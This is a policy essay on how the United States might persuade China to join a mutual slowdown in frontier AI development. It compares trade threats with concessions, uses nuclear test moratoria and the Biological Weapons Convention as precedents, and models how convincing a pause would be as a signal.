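In their essay *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept that China won't sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown.

The threat makes staying out of a joint wait less attractive to China. Suppose China would gain 2 by staying out, because it catches up a little, and would lose 10 if the trade ended. China should then join if it thinks the United States is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat. The United States also has to lift the pressure if China agrees, or China gains nothing by agreeing.

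China can also throttle trade, which makes the American threat to do so less believable. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. Wu reports that at the September summit American officials were still trying to get shipments back to normal, and that the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If throttling trade would badly hurt American manufacturers, Beijing could reasonably see a less than 20% chance that Washington would go through with it.

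The United States has also already used its strongest leverage by cutting off most of China's access to the best AI chips. It could offer to restore access, but that would shrink the lead that makes waiting safe. Threatening to restrict other trade would avoid this problem, but it would support the Chinese view that the whole project is meant to contain China. A country that joined under pressure would also be tempted to cheat, and cheating on a research wait is hard to detect.

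The United States might do more to persuade China to wait with an offer than with a threat. The Asia Society found that tariffs now bother Chinese companies less than export controls and the American lists of foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to. Removal from those lists was the goodwill gesture the companies asked for most, and they described it as easy for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. The United States could start by removing companies that don't train frontier models. China would still be in second place, but it would get something in return for waiting.

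### When one power stopped first

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests and its rivals had large ones planned, so it gave up little by stopping. The United States and Britain carried on testing, and the Soviet Union began again in the autumn.

A second offer worked better. In August 1958, a day after Western and Soviet-bloc scientists finished a report on how a monitoring network could detect tests, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. After two last Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing for almost three years without a treaty. The offer had a date, a condition and a time limit, and anyone with the right instruments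 could tell whether the others were complying.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would end the halt, and it resumed testing on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever. It must have been preparing for some time, but the instruments could only detect explosions. The United States restarted with underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

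In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. By the same logic, the United States and China would find it easier to agree on a wait before release, which others can partly see, than on the wait before research use that Amodei wants.

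Mikhail Gorbachev went first again on 6 August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused. It said it still needed tests to keep its weapons modern and reliable, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of its own. Gorbachev extended the halt several times but ended it in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

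His halt had one useful side effect. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, a degree of openness the Soviet Union had long resisted. When he announced another halt in October 1991, with the Cold War nearly over, the US Congress followed within a year. The second attempt succeeded mainly because relations had changed, but the earlier monitoring work probably helped.

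The United States gave up biological weapons first, and the Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them but did not comply. Richard Nixon renounced the weapons unconditionally in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Diplomats agreed on the treaty by 1972. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

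The treaty had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon either, and assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. Nixon's restraint was real, but the people it might have reassured couldn't see it. Outsiders can't see a research wait either, and evaluators Anthropic invited won't reassure a Chinese official who distrusts the company's motives.

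Nixon also gave up something his advisers thought a nuclear power hardly needed. Neither the US nor the Chinese government sees frontier AI that way, so his example is weak evidence about whether a rival would copy a major sacrifice.

### Pausing first as a signal

The AI Futures Project would go much further than a waiting period. Lifland says it wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and to resume research if the talks fail.

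A pause is a good signal only if a country that wasn't serious would be unlikely to do it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington sincerely wants a joint slowdown. A sincere government would pause for a long time with probability 80%, and an insincere one with probability 10%. If Beijing then sees a long pause, it should raise its estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

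Now suppose the pause is so short and convenient that an insincere government would also do it 60% of the time. The estimate then rises only to about 36%. In a trust dilemma where each side will wait only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to wait, the long pause would be enough but the short one wouldn't. The Soviet halts of 1958 and 1985 both began just after the Soviet Union had finished testing, which may be why they persuaded so few people in Washington.

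But a convincing signal uses up the lead. Suppose the United States wants to keep at least three months of its lead and China doesn't slow down at all. A full pause then shortens the lead by a month for every month of talks. If researchers must instead use an older model that makes them a quarter slower, as in the earlier example, the lead shrinks by only about a week for each month of waiting.

| American lead at the start | Time for talks under a full pause | Time for talks under a continuous research wait |
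|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 5 months | 20 months |

The last column would shrink if each new model were a much better researcher than the one before, and both columns would grow if Chinese developers slowed for lack of American models to copy. But arms-control talks are slow. The first test ban treaty took almost five years to negotiate, and the biological weapons treaty opened for signature more than two years after Nixon's announcement. Under a full pause, the United States would probably have to decide whether to resume before it knew if the talks would succeed.

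That makes the plan for resuming development the hardest part of Lifland's advice. China can keep talking while it catches up if Washington sets no deadline, or wait out a deadline if there is one. If it waited out a deadline, though, it would face an American government that had tried cooperation and had a strong case for tighter controls. The Soviet restart in 1961 suggests another danger, that companies would prepare during the pause and race ahead when it ended.

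Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. Gorbachev's experience supports this fear, because a rival that sees an advantage in continuing may do so for 18 months while the other side waits. Amodei also believes AI can be built safely, and says in the passage Lifland quotes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees with him mainly about time. He reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, but expects this to take many years himself. If Lifland is right, the United States can't get that time without China's cooperation, however strong US chip controls are.

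Modest restraint by American companies hasn't visibly moved China so far. On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost", as Faisal reports. Two days later Gao Wen said that development was paramount. This was a weak test of whether American restraint can influence China, because the delays were short, private companies chose them, and Amodei was still asking for controls on China.

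A law could make a clearer offer, modeled on Eisenhower's. Congress could require a 60-day wait from a fixed date, showing that the rule bound American companies first, and extend it to 90 days if China required the same of its own developers. The 60-day wait would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. Staying out would be less attractive to China if it valued the extra 30 days of American waiting more than a slightly smaller gap with the United States, which depends on how much it fears an American accident. The United States would give up much less than in a full pause, so the offer would be weaker evidence of how far Washington was prepared to go.
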